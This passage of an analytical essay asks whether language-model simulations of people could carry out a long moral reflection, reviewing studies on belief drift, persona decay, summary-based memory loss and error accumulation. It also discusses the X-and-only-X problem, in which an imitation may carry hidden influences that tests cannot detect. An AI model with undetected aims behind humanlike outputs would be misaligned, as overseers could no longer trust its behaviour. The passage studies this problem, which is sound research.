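The longest deliberation in these comparisons was the Korean panel's three days of discussion, and most of the others took minutes. A long reflection would take years or centuries. To use the short tests as evidence about it, we would need to know how a person's first views relate to the ones they reach much later.

### Fast and slow judgments

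Before language models could imitate anyone well, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict what a person would think after careful work on a question, partly from the person's first guess. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page by Ought, the research organisation that ran the study with Oxford University, estimates that a single careful answer could take five hours. First guesses take almost no time, so the researchers hoped that a program could learn from many guesses and a few careful answers.

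Some questions required rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others were about whether a politician's statement was true, and people could search the web to answer them. For the estimates, each person had 15 seconds to enter a probability, then another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. The limits for the political statements were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments, none of which took more than eight minutes.

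The researchers then hid some of the final answers and had several algorithms predict them. On the estimates, always answering 50% gave a mean squared error of 0.138, and the best algorithm reduced this to 0.098. When the researchers removed about 97% of the slow answers from the training data, its error rose only to 0.114, so the quick answers were useful. But this algorithm ignored who was answering and predicted how people in general would answer each question, which doesn't help distinguish one person's reflection from another's.

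Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were a poor test of the idea, because the slow answers were too similar to the fast ones. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, so real differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the algorithms of the time also couldn't learn much from a question's wording. Language models have largely solved this last problem, but not the other two. Evans and colleagues suggested using tasks in which answers improve steadily with more work, collecting many more answers per person, and asking questions on which people aren't all trying to guess the same fact. Moral questions would fit the last suggestion well. They started asking researchers how useful they found particular machine-learning papers, but too few volunteered, and Ought has since discontinued the website that collected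 the data.

Later data sets cover much longer periods. Zhang and Ma also simulated participants in an American study that questioned the same people in 16 waves between April 2020 and January 2021. But they updated each simulation's record with the person's other answers from the same wave, so this did not test whether the simulations could forecast how anyone would change. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) uses household panels, which record the same people's values repeatedly over many years. A researcher could give a model someone's answers from such a panel up to 2015 and have it predict their answers for 2025. This would test whether the model can predict change over time, although marriages, illnesses and the news probably change people's values at least as much as reflection does.

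The effect of a short delay may also be a poor guide to the effect of a long one. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a finding that people who have to wait before judging whether someone broke a rule stick more closely to the rule's wording. Its authors would not expect a longer wait to strengthen this effect.

### How a model's opinions change as it reads and argues

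A simulation that reflects for a long time has to read and argue, and that text can affect its later answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues measured this effect in models that were not imitating anyone in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025). They asked a model some questions, had it debate another model, read long texts or do research on the web, and then asked the questions again. They also gave it tasks in which its choice of tool implied an opinion, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The table shows the percentage of opinions and actions that changed.

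| Model | Debate: opinions | Debate: actions | Reading: opinions | Reading: actions | Research: opinions | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
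| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

The debates lasted ten rounds. Half the questions were moral dilemmas. The other half were possibly harmful requests that the researchers chose because one model would answer and the other would refuse, so the debate figures probably exaggerate how unstable the models are on ordinary questions. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 by giving it relevant information, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its opinions. In a separate test of conversation length, stated opinions changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing in later ones. A short test that measures only stated opinions could therefore miss much of the effect.

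In the reading task, the models read political writings of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions. Their opinions generally moved towards the author's. With two conservative works, more reading generally led to more changes. With two progressive works, the changes came early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive. Research had less effect than reading, apparently because the research software kept only short excerpts and summaries.

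It isn't clear that the arguments in these texts persuaded the models. In a smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, and it still changed 90% when the researchers blacked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each topic. It would be odd for a person to change their mind about gun control after reading a book with the passages on gun control removed. But the result varies between models, since the figure for DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, and the software that chose the sentences may have missed some relevant ones.

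People's opinions also change when they read. Geng and colleagues compared each model only with its own earlier answers, so their results don't show whether models change more than people do.

### How long a persona lasts

A simulation also has to keep simulating the same person. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost the character's knowledge and style, and stepped out of the role more often. They returned to the way they answer without an assigned character, rather than becoming erratic. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the characters' answers from these default answers had fallen by 41%. This happened even though the conversations fitted easily into the context windows,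 so the character's description was still in the models' input. Larger models kept more of the character, but even the largest lost some of it.

The loss was greater when the user wanted help with practical tasks than when the user interviewed the character about itself. Working through a moral problem is probably more like the practical tasks, since the focus is on the problem rather than the person.

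*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper decline with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and other models rated the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns, half of them the student's, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full description three times during the conversation left it at 13.2. In the best method, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with that at the start and wrote a specific correction, which left the rating at 18.9. A real student might also show fewer symptoms as the conversation moved on, so some of the fall may not be an error.

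In a long reflection, this kind of correction would undo well-argued changes of mind along with the drift, because it pulls the simulation back to how it behaved at the start. The reminders in the Korean debates had much the same effect.

Where the description appears in the prompt also seems to matter. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), a long-running agent returned to its default identity once the persona was missing from its standing instructions, even though the persona was still present in the earlier conversation. The default character isn't entirely stable either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models drift from it when users push them to reflect on their own workings or confide in them about emotional troubles, and a long moral reflection might well include both.

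If the persona fades, the conclusions will depend more and more on the underlying model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model discuss controversial topics with each other for 20 turns. Conversations that began with the same statement developed differently depending on the model, while repeat runs with the same model ended in similar places. When the copies had no assigned sides, Grok 4.1 settled on more supportive positions than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Ko and Geiping also cite a 2025 Anthropic finding that in over 90% of open-ended conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the discussion moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols. None of these models was imitating a particular person, but if a panel of simulated philosophers reached a serene consensus after a year, it would be wise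 to check whether the underlying model reaches the same consensus by itself.

### Running out of memory

At 100 tokens a second, a language model fills a context window of a million tokens in 10,000 seconds, or two hours and 47 minutes. If the window also has to hold a personal record as long as Turchin's 300,000 tokens of core facts, just under two hours remain for reflection. A person who talked for eight hours a day for a century would produce about 3.5 billion tokens, enough to fill the window 3,500 times, or a window ten times as large 350 times.

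The simulation therefore can't reread its whole reflection at each step. Current agents usually deal with this by summarising. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the model typically summarises its progress when its context window is 90% to 95% full, then continues in a new window that starts with the summary.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested what survives this process. They put 20 unusual requirements, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three, into a long conversation about a software project. After one round of summarising, 91% of the requirements survived; after two, 62%; and after three, 46%. Where a requirement had been lost, the model confidently used the ordinary default. At the same average rate of loss, about 8% would survive ten rounds.

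A person's moral outlook contains many exceptions of this kind. A man might think, for example, that promises to the dead bind as strongly as promises to the living. If a summary leaves this out, the model will substitute a more common view, and nobody will notice the gap. Zahn and Chana compressed their conversation 31-fold over the three rounds, and a longer summary would lose less. They also avoided losing facts by storing them word for word in a separate database. A builder could protect the original's personal record in the same way.

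It is harder to protect the thoughts that come up during the reflection, since the model has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary, which then doesn't show which one took place. For example, one simulation might give up meat because of animal suffering and another because of the climate. If both summaries record only that the person now opposes eating meat, the simulations will react in the same way to meat grown without animals, although the people they simulate might not. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that each new summary is made from the previous one, so it can only lose more information. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can also distort the strength of a preference that remains, so that a mild dislike might eventually become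 a principle.

People also forget most of their own thinking, and few can say how they came to hold all their opinions. But what they remember depends on what struck them, whereas a summary's content depends largely on what the underlying model treats as important.

The builder could instead keep the full transcript and have the simulation search it. But a search by subject would miss relevant remarks in other discussions, as it does with personal records. The builder could also fine-tune the model on the reflection so far, which removes the limit on length. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on people's real interview answers, contradictions increased. Here the model would be trained on the simulation's own output, so it would learn the simulation's earlier mistakes as if the original person had made them.

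### How errors accumulate

A simple equation shows how much depends on what happens to these errors later:

e(t+1) = c·e(t) + ε.

Here e(t) is the gap between the simulation's views and those the original would hold after *t* steps of the same reflection. A gap of 0 is a perfect match, and a gap of 1 means nothing distinctive of the original is left. The number *c* is the share of the existing error that carries over into the next step, and ε is the new error each step adds, for example through a poor summary. If *c* is below 1, the error settles at ε/(1 − *c*), which is 0.1 when *c* is 0.9 and ε is 0.01. If *c* is 1 or more, the error grows without limit.

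The table shows the error for four values of *c*, assuming a perfect match at the start and ε = 0.01. Errors above 1 have no exact meaning, because by then the simulation has already stopped resembling the person.

| *c* | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.10 | 1.7 | 144 |

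After ten steps, the errors in the last three rows look the same. A short experiment could hardly distinguish them, although only one of them eventually levels off. Even a simulation that matched its original very well for ten steps could have any of these three kinds of error. This seems the strongest reason not to extend the existing results to years of reflection.

A value of *c* below 1 describes reflection that converges, because later steps correct earlier mistakes. If a simulation is wrong about how many animals farms kill each year, it may look the number up, which removes the mistake however large it was. In reflection that depends on its path, *c* is above 1. For example, a simulation might take an argument about future generations slightly more seriously than the original person would. It would then read different books and answer different objections, each taking it further from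 where the original would have gone.

Real reflection probably includes both steps that reduce existing error and steps that increase it. A few large increases can outweigh many small reductions, so a simulation could drift away from the person even if nine in ten of its steps reduce the error. For example, if nine steps each reduce the error by a tenth and the next one triples it, the error after all ten is 0.9⁹ × 3, or about 1.16 times what it was, before adding any new error.

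Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted an equation of this form to simulated conversations in which language models either rewrote a passage under scripted instructions or played customers. They measured how far several models' word probabilities were from GPT-4.1's. The gap levelled off after a few turns, and reminding the models of their goal usually reduced it. In the eight-turn rewriting task, the fitted numbers for Llama 3.1 70B correspond to a *c* of about −0.05, so one turn's error had almost no effect on the next turn's.

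This is less encouraging for reflection than it looks. The models rewrote the same passage under the same rules each time and could return to those rules whenever they strayed, whereas a person reconsidering their values has no such fixed rules. Eight turns are also too few for a good estimate. For a smaller Llama model with reminders, the fit gives a *c* of about −1.4, which would mean larger and larger swings. In the longer ADHD conversations, the ratings were still falling at turn 28.

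Nobody can directly measure the simulation's error over a long reflection, because that would require knowing what the person would have concluded. Researchers can run the simulation many times and check whether the runs reach the same conclusion. But the runs may agree only because they have all drifted to the underlying model's default view, as the groups in the Korean debates seem to have done. The error would then level off at the difference between the model's view and the person's, however large that is.

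### Emulations and living people drift too

A defender of simulations can reply that nobody's values stay fixed. People at seventy often disagree with what they believed at twenty, and the values of a brain emulation that spent centuries thinking might change even more. If the outcome of reflection depends strongly on the path it takes, two perfect emulations of the same woman could reach opposite conclusions after reading the same books in a different order. There would then be no single conclusion for a simulation to match, and the most one could ask is that it reach each possible conclusion about as often as she would.

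A simulation shouldn't have to stay the same, as this reply says. But it tends to drift towards the default of its underlying model, which is the same for everyone the model simulates, whereas an accurate emulation would change through the person's own habits of mind. A thousand emulated people would probably drift in many directions, and some of them might notice where others had gone wrong. That check could be lost with simulations on one model, because they could all drift the same way.

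Philosophers use reflective equilibrium, a method named by John Rawls, to describe how people's views should change. People go back and forth between their general principles and their judgments about particular cases, revising either until they fit together. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that the judgments should be made with time to reflect and knowledge of the relevant facts, and that the result stays open to revision. On this view, a change is legitimate if it responds to something the person would accept as a reason, such as a new fact or a contradiction in their views. It should also be reversible if the reason turns out to be false. A change is drift if it comes from repetition, the length of a conversation or a sentence missing from a summary. Grok 4's changes of opinion look more like drift by this standard, since they persisted after the most relevant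 sentences were removed.

The standard may be slightly too strict, because people also change through experiences they couldn't express as an argument, such as caring for a dying parent. A simulation has only text about such experiences.

Coherence alone would be a bad test of progress. If a summary drops the man's belief about promises to the dead, his remaining views may fit together better, even though nobody has given him a reason to abandon that belief.

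The original could limit the error by checking the reflection regularly. With *c* at 1.1 and ε at 0.01, the error passes 1 at step 26, but if the original fully corrected it every ten steps, it would never exceed 0.16. The reflection could then go no faster than the original can read and think about it, which would lose much of the speed that made simulations attractive. The original would also have to follow the arguments closely. Otherwise they might reject a conclusion as drift only because they had not yet done the thinking behind it.

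## Does copying what a person says copy how the person thinks?

A brain emulation would copy the parts of a person that produce what she says, so a good one should respond to a new question as she would. A language-model simulation only has to match a record of what she said, and many ways of thinking could have produced the same record.

### Two simulations that agree on everything so far

Suppose Clara has answered hundreds of moral questions, and two builders have each made a simulation of her. Both simulations add up how much people gain and lose from a choice, but the first counts everyone who will ever live, while the second counts only the people who will exist whatever Clara chooses.

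| Question | First simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|
| May a factory poison a village well to save a little money? | No | No |
| May a doctor break a promise to one patient to save five others? | Yes | Yes |
| May a city close a popular park to build a hospital? | Yes | Yes |
| May we use up the good soil, leaving people in 300 years much worse off? | No | Yes |

The simulations give different answers about the soil because a large change in farming affects who meets whom, and therefore who is born. None of the people living with the poor soil in 300 years would have existed if we had kept the good soil, so the second simulation leaves them out. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Both simulations would still have perfect scores if Clara answered another thousand questions about people who already exist. A long reflection about the far future would reach the soil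 question almost at once.

A record of a person's answers doesn't determine how they would answer new questions. If Clara has answered 500 of 520 yes-or-no questions, there are 2²⁰ ways to answer the other twenty, just over a million, and all of them fit her record. Most are bizarre, but something other than the record has to rule them out. Christiano's 2012 definition did this by taking the simplest program that fits the brain data. A language model relies on what usually follows a record like hers in text.

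Everyday behaviour can also hide how a person thinks. In *What People Almost Did*, Kim and Boggust (2026) describe one teenager who drafts a post, worries about who will see it and deletes it, and another who never thinks of posting, so neither leaves a record. Fears about privacy also make some teenagers withdraw and others share too much. Similarly, a man whose letters never question his church may have no doubts, or he may have left them out because of who might read the letters. If he was hiding doubts, he would probably change much more in private reflection than if he had none.

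Kim and Boggust accept that matching behaviour is enough for someone who only wants predictions. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) agrees, but warns that researchers often show that their simulated people are believable and then use them to explore situations nobody has observed, where the mechanism matters. It cites a review in which 22 of 35 simulation studies relied mainly on believability. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) gives a similar warning about changed conditions. A long reflection needs only predictions, but nearly all of them concern situations nobody has observed.

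### X and only X

Exact imitation reproduces a person's thinking in full detail, as a perfect emulation would, while efficient imitation is meant to reach the same conclusions with less computation. Language-model simulations are at best efficient imitations, so they are exposed to what the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the X-and-only-X problem.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) illustrates the difficulty of getting X and only X with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can check that the program solves them, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. X in this example is solving the cube. For a simulation of Clara, X is answering as she would. A high score on X doesn't rule out some other influence on the answers, perhaps one too weak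 to notice until the thousandth step of an argument.

Yudkowsky argues that exact imitation would avoid the problem, because an exact copy's output has only the properties the human already has. If the imitation is inexact, its safety depends on the kind of error. A copy that differed from Christiano only by being five IQ points duller would probably be about as safe as he is. But if all we know about a copy is that people can't tell it from a human, it could have any flaw that people can't detect. The test in which experts tried to pick out Dennett's answers was of this weaker kind.

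Imitating someone can also be harder than outperforming them. In Yudkowsky's example, it is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. Simulations may therefore not improve as much as the models behind them, and a model's extra ability can make a simulation less accurate, as when nearly all simulated survey respondents knew the number of African countries.

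In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano accepted that perfect imitation would solve the problem but called it implausible. He hoped that a more capable AI could inspect a weaker one's workings for unwanted aims, and that researchers could find the situations in which it was likely to behave badly, though he considered both hard.

### Christiano and Nesov on prediction

Christiano later discussed imitation online with Vladimir Nesov, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong. By then Christiano wanted real people to do the deliberating while an AI kept them safe. Nesov saw an advantage in not having to work out how to imitate people efficiently. He wrote that exact imitations are too inefficient to be useful, but that they are the only ones clearly free of systematic tendencies that the originals don't have.

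Christiano replied that an AI might not need to imitate people, because it could reason about what they would conclude. He argued that calibrated predictions about a person can take vastly less computing power than the person's own thinking, whereas perfect imitation probably takes vastly more. A predictor is calibrated if about 70% of the things it rates as 70% likely turn out to be true.

He is surely right about ordinary behaviour. A woman can predict that her husband will refuse a second helping without modelling his neurons. But a predictor can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one person from another. If 30% of people would accept some view after a century of thought, it only has to give a probability of 30% for everyone. This might be enough for Christiano's purpose, since an AI can keep people's options open without being able to predict what they will conclude. It is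 not enough to replace the deliberation, because someone who wants to know what Clara would conclude about the soil needs more than the average.

How hard it is to make a more informative prediction depends on the kind of thinking being predicted. To predict what a careful accountant will get when he multiplies two long numbers, a computer can do the multiplication itself, far faster than he can and without knowing anything about him. To predict a careless accountant's answer, it also has to know how he makes mistakes. Christiano's argument works best if moral reflection is like the careful accountant's work, so that everyone who does it well reaches the same answer. The argument would be weaker if predictions of people's considered views improved only when the predictor followed more of each person's own steps.

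Nesov answered that for a prediction to be useful, something inside the predictor must weigh the matter much as the original person would, and the result must depend on that weighing. For the prediction to be safe as well, this inner decision-making must not be systematically distorted, and nothing else that makes decisions may have much influence. This is X-and-only-X applied to prediction. Like Christiano, Nesov thinks an exact copy is unnecessary, in his case as long as the inner decision-making is similar enough in the ways that matter for values. But he doubts that ordinary prediction can be trusted to preserve what matters.

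Nesov's first claim is too strong for familiar behaviour, since insurers predict who will crash a car using formulas that contain nothing like a driver. The claim is more convincing for new questions, where the conclusion isn't in the person's past answers and has to be worked out. If simple statistics could predict how individuals react to unfamiliar arguments, that would be good evidence against it. The UK experiment on changes of mind found no such predictor, although its simulations may just have had too little information about each person.

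Nesov's worry about other influences is better supported. The invented Korean citizens often changed sides without hearing from anyone else, apparently because the underlying model favoured certain positions. If simulations' errors on unfamiliar questions had no common direction, that would count against Nesov. He accepted that prediction might produce clean imitations by default, but thought nobody knew whether it does.

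### Shortcuts that already contain values

Nesov also argued that the approximations in an efficient prediction depend on values. Predicting a century of Clara's thought exactly would mean predicting her colds and which book happened to be on the table, since such accidents could change her conclusions. Nobody wants them to, so a good predictor leaves them out. But the predictor's builder has to decide what counts as an accident. Suppose Clara feels disgust at the idea of breeding farm animals that can't feel pain. One builder might treat the disgust as noise, like a cold, while another might treat it as a first sign of a moral reason. Either way, the builder has made part of a judgment that was supposed to come from the reflection.

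This makes the procedure circular, because the approximation needs values and the values are supposed to come from the reflection. Nesov's suggestion is to look for a fixed point, meaning values that come out of the reflection unchanged when its approximations are based on them. There may be more than one, and some may be bad. As an invented example, let *v* be the weight, from 0 to 1, that the builders assume Clara would give to animals. Suppose the reflection returns

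new weight = 3*v*² − 2*v*³,

because a low assumed weight makes the predictor leave out more of her thoughts about animals. Starting from 0.4, repeated runs give 0.35, then 0.28, and eventually approach 0. Starting from 0.6, they give 0.65, then 0.72, and approach 1. Each end point confirms itself, so a builder who reached either would see nothing wrong.

Builders could test how much the choice of shortcuts matters by running the same reflection with different rules about what to leave out. If the conclusions hardly changed, the choice would matter less than Nesov fears.

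Nesov has also suggested a long reflection in which a language model writes many interacting stories, in enough detail for the characters to make real decisions. He argues that the characters need not be puppets if the AI doesn't interfere with their individual choices. But he calls it insurmountably difficult to find a starting model that hasn't already degraded human values too far.

### Imitating how someone learns

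A person who reflects for years also learns, and Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, doubts that imitation can capture this learning. He imagines a program that learns the video game Breakout over a million steps by changing its weights. A second network learns to imitate the program, and then its weights are frozen. To keep imitating the program as it improves, the second network would have to reproduce the effect of all the program's weight changes with its own weights fixed. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, and that the only practical way to find out where the learning leads is to run the learning process itself.

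Byrnes argues that language models can imitate "Joe today" and also Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he thinks they can't imitate the learning that takes Joe from one to the other, at least not well enough to extend it to years spent building a completely new field. If he is right, the low-compute prediction Christiano describes would fail for the parts of a long reflection that depend most on learning.

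Commenters replied that a model can write notes and build on them. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model trained without linear algebra is given textbooks on it in its context window. The model would have to interpret the textbooks and its own notes from scratch for every new token, with weights that encoded none of the concepts. One commenter thought well-chosen notes could make this quick enough, but nobody had run the experiment.

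Models have since done a good deal of original mathematics. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) mentions a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. This makes it risky to assume a low limit on what models can discover, but it doesn't answer the point about Joe, because a model can solve a problem without solving it as he would. Developers could also let a simulation keep updating its weights, but it would then learn by their algorithm, which is another influence besides Joe.

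### The case for simulating thought

*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticises simulations based on "demographics in, behavior out". It argues that a simulation should have what it calls reasoning fidelity. This means that one can trace how the simulation formed a belief, that the belief changes sensibly when circumstances change, and that the same pieces of reasoning reappear across topics.

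In a proposed method called GenMinds, a language model interviews someone about causes and reasons and turns the answers into a graph. One participant thought that more transparency about surveillance cameras would help investigations and reduce worries about privacy. In the resulting graph, setting transparency to "high" lowers the probability of privacy concern from 0.7 to 0.3 and of opposition to surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2. These numbers illustrate the method, and nobody checked them against a real change in the participant's opinion. Moore and colleagues tested similar belief networks, which barely improved predictions of how real people's beliefs changed.

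Li, Wu and colleagues don't expect perfect consistency from a simulation, so this standard is less demanding than it may seem. People contradict themselves, and a simulation should reproduce how a person came to hold two conflicting views. People also often invent reasons for their views afterwards, but even those reasons draw on their memories and values.

This is a fair reply, but a graph made from an interview is still fitted to what someone said. Clara might explain all her answers by saying that she doesn't want people to suffer, and both simulations could give the same explanation. Asking about reasons still narrows the possibilities considerably, since the two simulations might give different answers to the follow-up question "Which people?"

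Some evidence suggests that modelling people's reasons improves predictions of their responses. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to generate a person's likely beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and way of communicating before writing that person's response. On six collections of real comments, reviews, chats and emails, the model improved on the best alternative by an average of 16.3%. Its scores were still low, averaging 13.2 out of 100, compared with 10.4 for the next best method. In a separate test, 55.9% of 111 participants found the model's responses mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative.

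The training scored these beliefs and emotions by whether they fitted the person's written response, so the result doesn't show that the person had them. But the test used posts and articles outside the training data, which suggests that even guessed beliefs and emotions can help a simulation respond to new material.

### Do models reason as people do?

Researchers can also compare what models and people write or say while they work on a problem. Li, Kargupta and colleagues had people think aloud while solving problems assigned at random from a set of 30. They collected 1,346 attempts by people and 450 by 15 models on the same problems. They then used GPT-4.1 to label each attempt for 28 features of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal.

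The models' reasoning included every feature that people used, and 25 of the 28 features were more common in the models after adjusting for length. People showed more awareness of their circumstances and of their own knowledge and abilities. Their reasoning also tended to be much less coherent when they were wrong, averaging 1.81 out of 2 for logical coherence on correct attempts and 1.02 on incorrect ones. The models averaged 1.90 over all attempts, and their wrong answers remained highly coherent. That is a bad trait for a simulated moral thinker, because confusion often makes a person stop and reconsider.

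People leave practised steps unsaid when they think aloud, so some of the difference may come from the recording method. The models can also change how they reason when told to. The strongest models' scores on dilemmas rose by 18.8 percentage points when they were told to identify the conflicting positions, propose ways to resolve them and work out the consequences of each. But dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the grader compared the responses with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gain therefore doesn't show that the models reasoned more like people.

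*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) is closer to simulation than that comparison, in which the models were not imitating anyone. Researchers gave a model what a student had just said while using tutoring software and had it produce the student's next thought. The model's versions were too coherent, wordy and confident.

Other comparisons are more favourable. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), the model DeepSeek-R1 tended to reason longer about the everyday problems that people more often got wrong. This suggests that the same problems are hard for both, but they might still solve them differently, just as a person and a computer program might both take longer to multiply large numbers while using different methods. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) reports that extended reasoning made models draw conclusions from evidence in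 a more humanlike way. It also warns that the written reasoning may differ from the process that produces the answer.

Kim and Boggust therefore ask separately whether the written reasoning matches the person's and whether it matches the model's own computation. A simulation could give Clara's reasons almost word for word even though its answer came from the model's default opinion. They suggest changing one reason in the text and checking whether the simulated person's action changes appropriately. None of these comparisons tested whether a model reproduces how a particular person reasons about moral questions over time.

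### Emulations would be approximate too

A defender of simulations can point out that emulations would also omit things. Their builders would have to decide whether to include hormones, the brain's supporting cells and the chemistry inside each neuron. Brains are also noisy, so even an excellent emulation of Clara would soon have different thoughts from hers.

Leaving things out of an emulation could cause systematic errors. If the builders simplified the effects of stress hormones, every emulated person might be calmer than the original, and calmer people may judge some moral questions differently. A thousand emulated philosophers would then share an error, much as a thousand simulations run on one language model share its faults. But an emulation's builders could compare individual parts of it, such as one type of neuron, with the same parts of the brain, and might find the error without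 knowing anything about ethics. A language model has no part that corresponds to Clara's stress response, so its builders can compare only its behavior with hers.

The defender can also argue that a simulation need only preserve what affects the conclusion. If Clara opposes the death penalty only because courts sometimes convict innocent people, a simulation that has this reason and weighs it as she does could reach the same view she would after a debate about forensic evidence, even without her memory of her first bicycle. For a single question like this, Clara could list the considerations that matter to her and correct the simulation if it left one out.

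In a reflection lasting centuries, nobody knows in advance which considerations will matter. Clara's habit of distrusting arguments that suit her might make no difference for forty years and then determine whether she accepts a convenient theory about future people. An accurate emulation would have this habit, but a simulation might lack it and still say what she would say until then.

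## Should a simulation be faithful to the person or wiser than the person?

A simulation that reproduced all of Clara's habits of mind would reproduce the bad ones too. It would lose patience with an argument when she does, defend a view mainly because she had defended it before, and forget figures that don't suit her. Long reflection is supposed to correct such mistakes. The builders could remove these habits, but each removal would make the simulation a little less like Clara, and eventually its conclusions may no longer count as hers.

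Philosophers faced the same problem when they tried to define what is good for a person in terms of what she wants. They started from her wants because, as Robert Noggle puts it in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the standard for judging her life should not be completely alien to her own goals. But people want some things by mistake. The online essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water.

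### Ideal advisors

The usual remedy is to ask what the person would want if she knew more. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better of two things for a person is the one she prefers once she is fully acquainted with both. Richard Brandt looked for the desires that survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which include a perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of everything.

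Peter Railton adds a step by asking what a person's informed self would want her actual self to want, because the two may need different things. Someone who knows everything has no wish to check a film's start time, but she would want her less informed self to check it. The philosopher Connie Rosati called such accounts ideal-advisor theories. Most of them define a person's well-being, but much the same difficulties arise for her moral views.

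David Enoch objected that people who think desires create values have no good reason to correct the desires before deriving values from them. We replace a watch's dead battery because the right time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If whatever the watch showed were the right time, we would have no such reason to replace the battery.

Sobel replies that a desire based on false information is not really a desire for what the person would get. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester has her rinse her mouth between flavours, without having to decide which flavour she ought to like. In the same way, correcting a person's false beliefs shows what she wants without anyone having to decide what she ought to want.

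This reply seems right, but it only justifies showing a simulated person what an option would really be like. Making her kinder, more patient or more consistent would go beyond that.

### Objections from Sobel, Rosati and Velleman

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* sets out four objections that Sobel himself had made to these theories in 1994. One is that a person has many possible advisors, because her informed views at thirty may conflict with her informed views at sixty. He also argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another properly. For example, someone who has had many first kisses cannot experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone would.

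An advisor could perhaps live each life, forget it, and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life along with a thousand others may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive her mad. An advisor used to near-perfection might also think an ordinary life so poor that the person living it would be better off dead.

The essay's main reply is a parliament in which informed versions of the person, developed from different ages and along different paths, vote and bargain over what she should do. This gives a way to combine their views without any of them having to forget anything. But it doesn't clearly answer the objection about death, and no member will have lived every life. If most of the paths lead to madness, most members chosen at random would be mad.

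Eliezer Yudkowsky answered two of the objections in a comment on the essay. People feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, and he suggested that the advisor prefers death because ordinary life seems like a huge loss compared with her own position. An advisor who compared outcomes directly would not have this problem. He also doubted that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he does not want that to count as a reason to give him any.

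David Velleman objected to Brandt that facts have to reach a person in some form, such as a statistic, a story or a film, and that the form affects what she then wants. This is a particular problem for language models, because a text-only simulation can receive facts only as text, and someone has to choose that text.

Rosati raised two further problems, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. First, the person may not care what her advisor wants. Someone who freely points out her friends' faults might need more empathy to understand how this hurts them. An advisor with that empathy would want her to stop, but this might move her no more than a chocolate-lover's advice would move someone who hates chocolate. Second, an advisor who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity might have no character of her own left to make her prefer one.

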